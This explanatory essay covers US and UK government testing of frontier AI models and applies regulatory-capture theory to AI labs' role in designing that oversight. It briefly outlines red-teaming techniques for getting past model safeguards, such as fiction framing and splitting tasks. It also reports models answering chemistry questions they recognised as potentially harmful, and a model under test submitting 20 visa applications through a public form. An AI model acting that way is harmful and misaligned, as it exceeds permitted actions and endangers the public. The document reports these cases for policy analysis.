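# Government Oversight of Frontier AI Models and Industry's Influence on Its Design

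## Frontier models and the ways a government can review them

Government oversight of frontier AI consists of the rules, agreements and tests that public authorities use to examine the most capable AI models, usually before the public can use them. Britain and the United States each set up a testing institute in late 2023, and the European Union passed a general law on AI the following year. In the United States, the second Trump administration removed its predecessor's AI rules, as it had promised, but in June 2026 it ordered its own review for models skilled enough at hacking to worry the security agencies. The companies that build those models helped design the review. People still dispute how large a part they played and what effect it had.

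### Where the frontier begins

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, while a narrower one might only read X-rays. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats the frontier as a moving benchmark, so a model that was there two years ago may not be there now. The Center puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and says that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also building frontier models in the United States, as are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

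The definition "most capable of its time" doesn't help an official decide whether a rule covers a particular model. One clearer test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while the model learns from data. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach. A developer can work out the number before training starts, from the size of the chip cluster and the length of the run, and can hardly conceal a cluster that big. But compute is only a proxy for ability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and it doesn't show what a model is good at.

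The other way is to test what the model can do. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This threshold would cover a small model that hacks well but not a very large one that hacks badly, so it is surely closer to what officials care about than size is. But nobody can tell whether a model is covered until someone tests it, and the result depends partly on how hard the testers try. The benchmark is also secret, and *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, notes that the order doesn't define the category. A developer near the threshold therefore has to ask the government whether its model is covered,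 and outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold has moved.

Lawmakers can also add conditions about the company, such as its revenue. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill built on a framework it published in June 2026. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, summarises the framework as applying to makers of very large models whose annual AI revenue is above $500 million or whose annual AI research budget is above $1 billion. This test spares small firms the paperwork, but it would also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model.

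Exemptions can matter as much as thresholds. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the US review leaves out open-weight models from US companies. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. On security grounds alone, the exemption looks backwards, because an open release is the only kind a developer cannot withdraw if a danger is discovered later.

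### Inside a pre-release evaluation

A pre-release evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. In the United States, testers get access mainly through agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024, and Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that both agreements continue on renegotiated terms. Access ranges from the chat window a customer uses to a version with the safeguards switched off, which shows what the model can do without them. Testers may or may not get technical detail about the model's training.

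Next the testers run capability benchmarks, which are standardised exams for models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a recent one, DualChem, which the data company Scale AI built with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions, selected by experts and reviewed by PhD-level evaluators. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, in that the same synthesis process can yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. More troubling, models often recognised that a question had a possible harmful use and answered it anyway, and whether they answered did not follow the balance of risk and benefit in the question. Scale keeps the questions private because a model that was trained on them can score well without having the skill.

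The designers wanted to learn about uplift, the help a novice gets from the model beyond what the novice already knows. A score on 600 questions is a stand-in for uplift. Measuring it directly would require comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't, which is slow and expensive, and nobody would allow it for the worst substances. Exams also work better for models that answer questions than for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Checking only the booking may show a success, while reading every step would show that the agent made a serious mistake.

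Testers then attack the safeguards, a practice known in security as red-teaming. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them, and testers try to get past both by rephrasing a request, presenting it as fiction or splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. A successful attack shows roughly how much effort a determined user would need, but a failed one may mean either that the safeguards are sound or that the testers ran out of time.

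Finally, the testers report which tests they ran and what they found. The developer can use the report to fix faults, and officials can use it to decide whether to act, but the public may never see it. The early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Before release, a company can block nearly all government testing, because testers can't get the model without its consent. Once they have access, they can run benchmarks without further help, but red-teaming requires more cooperation because the company controls whether the safeguards are removed and how many queries testers may send. The testers write the report, but a nondisclosure clause can restrict who reads it. Private evaluators are in an even weaker position because the big developers can limit their access or drop them, as the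 Associated Press pointed out. Companies have less control after release, particularly over open-weight models. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on June 16, 2026, according to NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Testers can download such a model and test it without permission, but by then it is available to everyone else too.

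### From pledge to licence

The weakest form of oversight is the voluntary pledge, in which a company promises good conduct and usually risks only its reputation if it falls short. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is one such pledge. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes it as a single page on which six technology companies commit to safety policies, risk reviews and outside audits.

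A disclosure duty is stronger than a pledge because the law compels the company to reveal something, though the company remains free to carry on. Food manufacturers, for example, must print the sugar content on the label, but the labeling rule doesn't limit how much sugar they may sell. AI companies came under a similar duty in October 2026, when the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that they must report and remedy security incidents involving their models. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The force's statement mentioned no penalties, so the duty is not much stronger than a pledge.

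In voluntary testing, an outsider examines a product only if its maker agrees. American makers of lamps and toasters send them to the private laboratory UL for a safety mark that no general federal law requires. Few makers skip it, because shops and insurers like to see the mark. CAISI's agreements and the framework under Executive Order 14409 are also voluntary, and some in the industry expect similar market pressure to take part. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the security firm EdgeRunner AI, said in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* that voluntary steps often turn into market expectations, especially for firms that sell to government agencies.

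Under mandatory testing or audits, developers cannot opt out of review. The Associated Press compares this approach to car safety regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Carmakers must certify that their cars meet those standards, but they do not need official approval for each new model. Anthropic's draft bill would require similar audits of large AI developers. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk from a short list. A federal judge could then halt a model at the department's request, but only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

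Under licensing, the strongest form of review, a product may not be sold unless a regulator approves it. A drug company, for example, needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new medicine. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any such power over AI models. A writer for Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, argued that the administration could not lawfully have claimed that power without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped the attempt.

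A request that is voluntary in law may still be hard to refuse if the government has enough other ways to put pressure on a company. The Center for American Progress argues that this has already happened. It says the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market ten days after the order, and that OpenAI agreed to limit a launch when asked soon afterwards. The think tank opposes the administration, and one company's compliance is weak evidence for a "regime". Still, whether a rule is closer to a pledge or a licence depends on what happens to a company that declines, as well as on the rule's wording.

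### The agencies and the developers

Executive Order 14409 spreads the American work over several bodies, and Britain has one main tester.

| Body | Part in reviewing frontier models |
|---|---|
| CAISI, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at the Commerce Department | Signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations |
| National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency | Its director sets the classified threshold for covered frontier models |
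| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks and helps design the voluntary framework |
| Treasury | Helps lead the design of the framework and forms a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House | Coordinates cyber policy; the NSA director consults its head on the threshold |
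| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests frontier models for the British government |
| Main developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI; Meta and Nvidia also build frontier models |

The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (the Hindustan Times printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). CAISI remains the more familiar name. The institute is allocated $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The two sometimes work together, and NIST lists a joint exercise among its news.

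### Why a deregulating government wants early access

When a government calls itself deregulatory, it means that it intends to remove rules and be slow to add new ones. The first section of Executive Order 14409 reflects this approach, crediting the administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of its predecessor. The Commerce Department took the same position when it founded CAISI in 2025. In the announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" but kept model testing for national security purposes.

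Critics doubt that the "deregulatory" label fits. In her 2026 *Science* essay *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of Biden's term, concedes that the administration rescinded Biden's policies. But she finds the word "deregulation" misleading because the same administration used federal power to override the states' AI laws. In June 2026, Axios's *AI+ Government* newsletter made a related point about a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without published rules. Both observations seem right, but neither shows that the administration's description of itself is a lie, because "deregulatory" describes how many standing rules a business must obey, not how often officials will step in.

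Governments have security reasons to review frontier models. A model that finds flaws in software for the people who maintain it can find the same flaws for a thief or a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which showed striking skill at this in April 2026, made the problem urgent. If officials see such a model a few weeks early, they can patch government systems and give hospitals, banks and utilities access to it before attackers have anything comparable. The Congressional Research Service compares frontier models with lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and which governments have long wanted to monitor. It also notes that a government that stores sensitive details of unreleased models on its own computers gives spies a reason to break in.

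Such a government therefore wants information and a head start. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, read the June order as an attempt to reconcile an anti-regulatory stance with security risks too serious to ignore. The resulting oversight is narrow. The order's benchmark covers cyber skills, and CAISI also looks at biological and chemical weapons, but neither would catch a model that treated job applicants unfairly. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the same institute, told the Associated Press that the national-security framing overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

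Even a narrow review needs decisions. Someone has to say which models count, who examines them, for how long, and what follows if a model does badly. The order gives an outline: an NSA threshold, federal testers, up to 30 days of access before a model goes to other trusted partners, and nothing at all on the consequences of a bad result. Agencies finished the detailed framework in August 2026, but in September CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, reported that the White House had not published it. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still counted among the unknowns which models it covers and who may read it. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

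The order directs the agencies to design that framework "with AI developers", which makes sense because the developers know their models far better than any official does. They also have the most to lose from a strict review. Scholars call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation towards its own interest, and a voluntary review that officials design with the companies under review is an obvious place to look for it. Who, in practice, decides what the review covers, who does the testing, how long it lasts and what consequences follow?

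## The theory of regulatory capture and how capture is proved

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public, and that rules which hurt the public are mistakes. Stigler thought that blaming a transport commission for favouring railways made as much sense as blaming a grocer for selling groceries. His article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but most discussions of capture now begin with it.

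### What an industry buys, and how it pays

Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new rivals, curbs on competing products (such as margarine, for butter producers) and fixed prices. The drawback of cash is that it attracts newcomers who want a share. His example was the American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He reckoned that the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if refiners had not had to share it with everyone who then opened a refinery. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry.

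Stigler's best evidence came from state weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. If the limits followed economic interests, they should have been stricter where rail hauls were short and looser where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. This pattern held across the states, and the three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, though only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. It is hard to think of a reason for that rule other than protecting the railways. The statistics alone are weaker evidence, because they show that the limits suited the railways but not that the railways brought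 them about.

Stigler wrote that an industry gives a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources, in return for favourable regulation. The resources include campaign money, fund-raising work and jobs for party workers. The theory must also explain why the voters who lose from this exchange don't stop it.

Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people one dollar and pays the $300 million to five firms, $60 million each. If writing to a member of Congress costs a voter three dollars in time and postage, the voter would lose two dollars by writing even if the letter were certain to kill the rule. A firm that spends $5 million on lobbying, and thereby raises the rule's chance of adoption from 50% to 60%, gains a tenth of $60 million, or $6 million, on average. It comes out ahead even if the other four firms contribute nothing.

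Voters could match that $5 million with less than two cents each, but collecting two cents from a person costs more than two cents, and everyone would rather someone else paid. The same problem arises even if the rule is a net loss for the country. If it cost each person two dollars and paid the firms $300 million in total, the public would lose twice what the firms gained, but the three-dollar letter would still cost a person more than the rule did.

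Stigler argued that even a politician who passed a hundred such rules could not be beaten by a coalition of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and the rest, because many of those people like one item on the list. His theory does allow for an industry to lose when the people who would pay are few and organised. For example, veterinarians, whose customers are livestock farmers, got their licensing laws later in the states with the most livestock.

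In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman models regulation as a compromise between an industry and consumers. A politician sets the price that the industry may charge. A higher price loses her support among consumers, who vote, but gains her support from the industry as its profit rises. She raises the price until another cent would lose her as much support as it gains. Near the price a monopolist would choose, another cent adds almost nothing to profit but still loses consumers' support, so she stops below that price. The industry therefore gets a higher price than it would under competition, but a lower one than it wants. The compromise changes when voters begin to pay attention.

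### Paying a regulator to keep quiet

Stigler and Peltzman treat the government as one seller. In practice, a legislature writes the law and an agency applies it, and the agency knows things that the legislature doesn't. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a working paper that became a standard article in 1991, examines the consequences. In its model, the only thing the regulator can sell is its agreement to withhold information from the legislature.

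The model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm is a monopoly that Congress pays to produce something, and only the firm knows whether its technology is efficient. Congress sees the total cost but can't tell whether a high cost comes from bad technology or low effort. It must offer terms that an inefficient firm would accept, so an efficient firm can pose as an inefficient one, reach the same cost with less effort and keep the part of the payment meant to cover the extra effort.

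The agency investigates and sometimes learns that the firm is efficient. It can then prove this to Congress or say that it found nothing, but it cannot invent evidence. If it reports, the firm loses the profit it makes by posing as inefficient, so the firm will pay up to that amount for the agency's silence. Such payments are wasteful because cash bribes can end in prison, and a dinner or the prospect of a job is worth less to an official than it costs the firm.

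Write Φ for what the firm gains from silence, s₁ for the agency's pay when it discloses, s₀ for its pay when it says it found nothing, and λ for the extra that a firm must spend to get one dollar's worth of benefit to the agency. The agency will tell the truth if

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

To prevent capture, the agency's reward for disclosure must be large enough that replacing it would cost the firm at least as much as the agency's silence is worth to the firm. Suppose silence is worth $10 million and λ is 1, so each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm two dollars. A $5 million reward is then just enough, because the firm would have to spend $10 million to match it.

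Congress can satisfy the condition either by raising the reward for disclosure or by reducing what is at stake, which means changing the firm's contract so that the firm gains less from posing as inefficient. If that change lowers Φ to $4 million, a reward of $2 million is enough. But the new contract is closer to simple reimbursement of costs, so an inefficient firm has less reason to economise. Laws outside the model can also help. A ban on gifts, for example, raises λ.

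In this part of the model, no one pays bribes because Congress has designed the rules so that none is worth paying. The threat of bribery still makes the contracts worse, so a clean record is weaker evidence against capture than an investigator might hope. The model also changes which groups we should expect to have influence. An agency's discretion consists in hiding information, so it is useful to groups that gain from concealment. Consumers who want more output at a lower price gain nothing when the regulator hides information, and in the model they have no power even when they organise.

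Part of Laffont and Tirole's theory carries over to AI testing. Government testers bound by a nondisclosure clause may know things about a model that Congress does not, and nobody has to pay them to stay silent. Other parts fit badly. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress wants what is best for society, which they concede is an oversimplification. They also assume that Congress can tie an agency's income to what the agency reports, but civil servants rarely earn a bonus for an embarrassing finding.

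In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue that a firm may prefer to reward a lenient official with a lucrative job later instead of a cash bribe. Hiring is public, so it shows the next official that the firm keeps its word, which a secret bribe cannot do. But in *A theory of soft capture*, Agrell and Gautier call the evidence that bribes and this "revolving door" influence regulators' decisions "scarce and inconclusive". They propose a model in which the firm influences the regulator through the information it supplies.

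### Capture without payment

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how an industry might come to dominate a regulator without buying anything from it. Wagner defines "information capture" as the excessive use of information, and of the burden of handling it, to gain control over what an agency decides. When an American agency makes a rule, it must consider every comment it receives, and the law doesn't limit how long comments can be. In Wagner's main example, pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, firms send letters, technical memoranda, formal comments, petitions to reconsider and notices of appeal, and agency staff struggle to keep up. Public-interest groups, which have fewer lawyers and engineers, drop out one after another until nobody is left to point out which material doesn't matter.

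A firm can win this way by wearing its opponents down, without persuading them. Wagner adds that this kind of capture can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, or when no firm is trying to manipulate anyone. One of her proposed remedies is for judges to defer more readily to an agency when the groups that argued over a rule were balanced.

James Kwak's theory of capture is about how officials think. His *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) opens with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. While the case was running, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that settled the legal question in the bank's favour by treating late fees as a form of interest. The regulator's officials may have done this without any bribe, because they saw the matter as a banker would.

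Kwak, quoted in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, says that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they regard as members of their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially. Engineers who regulate engineers share a training and a vocabulary with them, and quite possibly friends. Cultural capture seems to me the more plausible of the two versions for AI, where officials and developers have often come from the same small field, but it is also much harder to prove. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak admits that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology". An official who believes in light regulation will make the same decisions as one who has been culturally captured, and so will an official who has listened to the industry and correctly concluded that it is right.

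### Shutting rivals out and wearing rules down

Stigler described industries that wanted more regulation, of a kind that would hurt their competitors. Most people who complain of capture today mean an industry that wants less. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) distinguishes the two. In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. In corrosive capture, industry weakens, delays or prevents rules that would restrain it.

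A costly safety requirement can be a barrier to entry, with much the same effect as a formal ban on newcomers. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relates two examples that Peltzman gave fifty years after Stigler's article. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and a large company can bear the expense more easily than a small one. The Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its paperwork helped drive many small banks out of business. Both sets of rules may still be worth having despite their effects on small companies.

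Corrosive capture is harder to see, because it often results in inspections that no one carries out or rules that no one writes. One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is pre-emption, where a national authority overrides stricter local rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss also think that cultural capture works better for weakening regulation than for creating entry barriers. A whole industry can unite behind the message that rules are too heavy, whereas an entry barrier hurts some of its own members.

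They suggest that weakening a rule through the agency that administers it looks more like capture than weakening it through a process that voters have repeatedly endorsed. Trump campaigned on removing Biden's AI rules, so his second administration's removal of them is poor evidence of capture on its own. How agencies then used the discretion they kept is better evidence.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests have reduced the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with none, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. Stigler's followers tended to go straight from finding capture to recommending deregulation. That makes sense when capture is strong and creates barriers to entry, but corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, calls for roughly the opposite.

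### Three tests

Stigler inferred a law's purpose from who gained by it. This test is too easy to meet. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. The dollar-each rule in the example above would produce the same list of winners and losers even if it also prevented an epidemic.

Striking quotations have misled people too. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon be attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new commission that regulated railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the commission was captured. But as Carpenter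 and Moss point out, the letter is an interested party's prediction and doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

Their own definition has more conditions. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interest, by that industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

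1. State what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that somebody else could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted on purpose to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

People usually skip the last step, proving intent, and offer a motive instead. A motive proves little, since nearly every regulated firm would like easier rules. Requiring intent also rules out some of what is called capture. The flood of paper that Wagner describes doesn't count if the firms that benefited never meant to swamp anybody, and Kwak's friendly regulators count only if firms set out to shape the way they think. One can reasonably object that this definition misses unplanned harms, which serve the public just as badly. I find that a persuasive reason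 to worry about those harms, but not to call them capture, because the remedy for a conspiracy differs from the remedy for a badly designed comment procedure.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly which interstate routes and approved their fares. It is the textbook example of capture, and Carpenter and Moss consider it the American case that comes closest to meeting all three tests.

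The public interest in airline regulation is fairly easy to state. Passengers want safe flights at fares not far above cost, and a new airline that can provide them should be allowed to. This view could be wrong, since open competition might have bankrupted airlines and left small towns without service, as the board's defenders feared. But it could be checked against airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which the board did not control and which charged much less for comparable distances.

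The evidence also meets the second test. Stigler noted in 1971 that the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline, meaning a carrier on the main long-distance routes, since its creation 33 years earlier. It is unlikely that no applicant in that time was good enough. Existing airlines plainly gained from the lack of new competitors, at passengers' expense. The board had not drifted from an earlier, better policy, so its record has to be compared with what it could have done under the same law.

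The case is weaker on the third test. In February 1975 Donald Baker, an antitrust official at the Justice Department, told a Senate subcommittee that regulatory agencies had generally used their broad discretion in favour of the industries they were supposed to regulate, and that the board was no exception. But Baker was arguing for a change in the law, and he described a general pattern rather than what the airlines did. The board had other possible reasons for keeping newcomers out. Its founders had lived through the Depression and distrusted competition, and the government subsidised airlines and could have had to pay them more if rivals took their best routes. Carpenter and Moss conclude that proof of the industry's part "remains elusive".

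The end of the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over routes and fares doesn't fit complete capture either. Congress voted in 1978 to phase it out, although most of the large airlines opposed the change.

If the best-known case falls short, the standard may be too high. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real capture, and say that false accusations are currently the more common error. That trade-off is sensible for scholars but less obviously right for a legislator deciding whether to trust an agency, because waiting for proof has its own risks and, as they acknowledge, citizens and policymakers must nearly always decide on inconclusive data. The tests can still help a legislator see which parts of an accusation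 are supported by evidence and which are guesswork.

They also explain why influence alone is not capture. An industry may push for a rule that the public needs anyway, as an honest meat-packer might push for inspections that expose dishonest ones. It may push for a bad rule but have no effect because officials had already decided. Its influence may also improve the result. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models an industry that can spend money either solely to win over a regulator or on information that both wins over the regulator and leads to better rules. The industry is willing to produce this information partly because it may gain influence, so a regulator whom no one could sway might know less.

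The AI developers who helped design the federal review had a motive and an opportunity to distort it, though people disagree about what the motive was. Proving capture also requires showing what a better review would have looked like and identifying when the companies' pressure moved officials away from it.

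## Four competing accounts of industry influence on AI oversight

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development under closer outside supervision. Within a week, the proposal had drawn two different accusations of capture. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser, suspected the two executives of seeking rules that would shut out competitors (entry-barrier capture). Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics, thought the supervision would be too weak to restrain them (corrosive capture).

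Other people argue that oversight can't work without developers, because they know the technology better than officials do. Others worry mainly that officials might use a review to punish companies they dislike. Each view has implications for which models a review will cover in practice, who will test them, how long testing will last and what will happen to a company that does badly.

### Rules that keep rivals out

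In August 2026, Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, objected to a standards body for AI that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported. The body would be along the lines of FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said that models would wait in line for their tests, China would win, and the scheme would "become pure regulatory capture". The remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile on a partisan site.

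In September Sacks went further, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He told Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI that they had a duopoly at the frontier. If their unreleased models frightened them, he said, they could slow down without an antitrust waiver or a new approval process, and if they didn't, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks would rather leave discipline to product liability, which makes sellers pay for the harm their products do. But a lab that slows down alone may let the other take the lead. Sacks's answer was that the two should agree not to build superintelligence, but antitrust law is meant to prevent this kind of agreement between dominant competitors to hold back a product.

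Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, argued in Townhall that audits are fixed costs that a large company absorbs easily and a start-up cannot, whereas liability grows with what a product does. (He says that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column.) If every developer had to buy the same $10 million audit each year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the audit, and a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%.

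Real audits would not be wholly fixed, because a small developer has fewer models and staff to examine. If the bill is a fixed sum F plus a fraction v of revenue R, its share of revenue is

F/R + v

With F at $2 million and v at 0.1%, the large lab pays 0.104% of its revenue and the start-up 4.1%. Both pay the same proportional rate, so only the fixed part puts the start-up at a disadvantage. Nobody yet knows how big the fixed part would be. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, four times the start-up's entire revenue, but a very large company chose to spend it, so it is weak evidence of what a law would require of a small one.

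Lawmakers can exempt small companies. According to Lawfare, an online law journal, the frontier AI laws in California and New York apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. The $50 million start-up then pays nothing, and the burden shifts to the middle-sized challenger. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on the $10 million audit, a hundred times the large lab's share. Start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them, and they could be right if, for example, big customers start asking every supplier for the audit that the law requires only of large suppliers.

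A start-up below a threshold "keyed to model size" would have nothing to comply with, so Erickson is mistaken to warn that Anthropic would clear such a threshold while start-ups would not. His worry does apply to a newcomer that trains a very large model on very little revenue.

Open-weight models are a second kind of rival. In July 2026 some critics wanted to treat Chinese open-weight models as products of intellectual property theft. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks said this would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, because American firms such as the coding company Cursor had built on a Chinese model. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, shares part of Sacks's suspicion about the labs' motives. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest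 problem*, he called their views on safety "very genuinely held" but opposed letting them form a "safety cartel". Unlike Sacks, he supports the European Union's binding duties on developers.

Rules meant to shut out rivals would likely have thresholds that cover challengers and open-weight developers, and would leave testing to a few approved bodies on good terms with the leading labs. They would also likely have strict sanctions, since a leader that expects to pass can accept a rule that blocks whoever fails, and long reviews, which are harder on small companies. A start-up with $50 million in cash and costs of $5 million a month spends a tenth of its money during a 30-day wait, while a large lab keeps selling its current model. But delay also hurts a leader whose rivals don't have to wait. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla, the software foundation, that open-weight models trail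 the best closed American ones by just over four months, so a 30-day hold on the closed models alone would use up nearly a quarter of that lead.

### Supervision without force

Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators desks inside the labs, and he compares them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have power over banks because the law requires their presence and the threat of fines backs them. Without that threat, he expects the arrangement to be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

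He also thinks pay would undo the evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who sits beside those employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of their jobs. If the evaluator earns as much as they do, the money quite possibly comes from people who have invested in Anthropic. This argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, but it does depend on the pay gap, and a government that wanted independent evaluators could pay them more.

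Yew and Judge (2025) make the wider charge in the title of their paper, *Anti-Regulatory AI: How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*. The suspicion is understandable, because a company that runs its own tests and publishes its own safety policy can tell lawmakers that the problem is being handled, and a voluntary arrangement then takes the place of a law. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a related argument in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

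Complaints about capture can also be used to defeat rules. In 2025, when Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the libertarian magazine Reason, in *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, advised scepticism whenever the head of an established firm calls for more regulation. That is sound advice, but it applies equally to people who profit from light regulation or none, such as investors in start-ups and large developers that would rather avoid inspection. They can easily make an accusation of capture, and it appeals to voters who distrust big companies. The accusation may still be true. Sacks's case against the labs and the labs' own case both have to be judged on their merits, and a company's past support for a safety rule, whatever its motive, is not enough reason for a lawmaker to drop it.

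If industry is hollowing out oversight, we would expect thresholds to be high, narrow or unpublished, so that they cover few models and few dangers. Labs would be able to choose the testers or send them away. Reviews would be short, labs could release their models when time ran out, and a bad result would have no consequence beyond embarrassment. Lobbyists would also press for federal law to override stricter state rules.

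### What only the developers know

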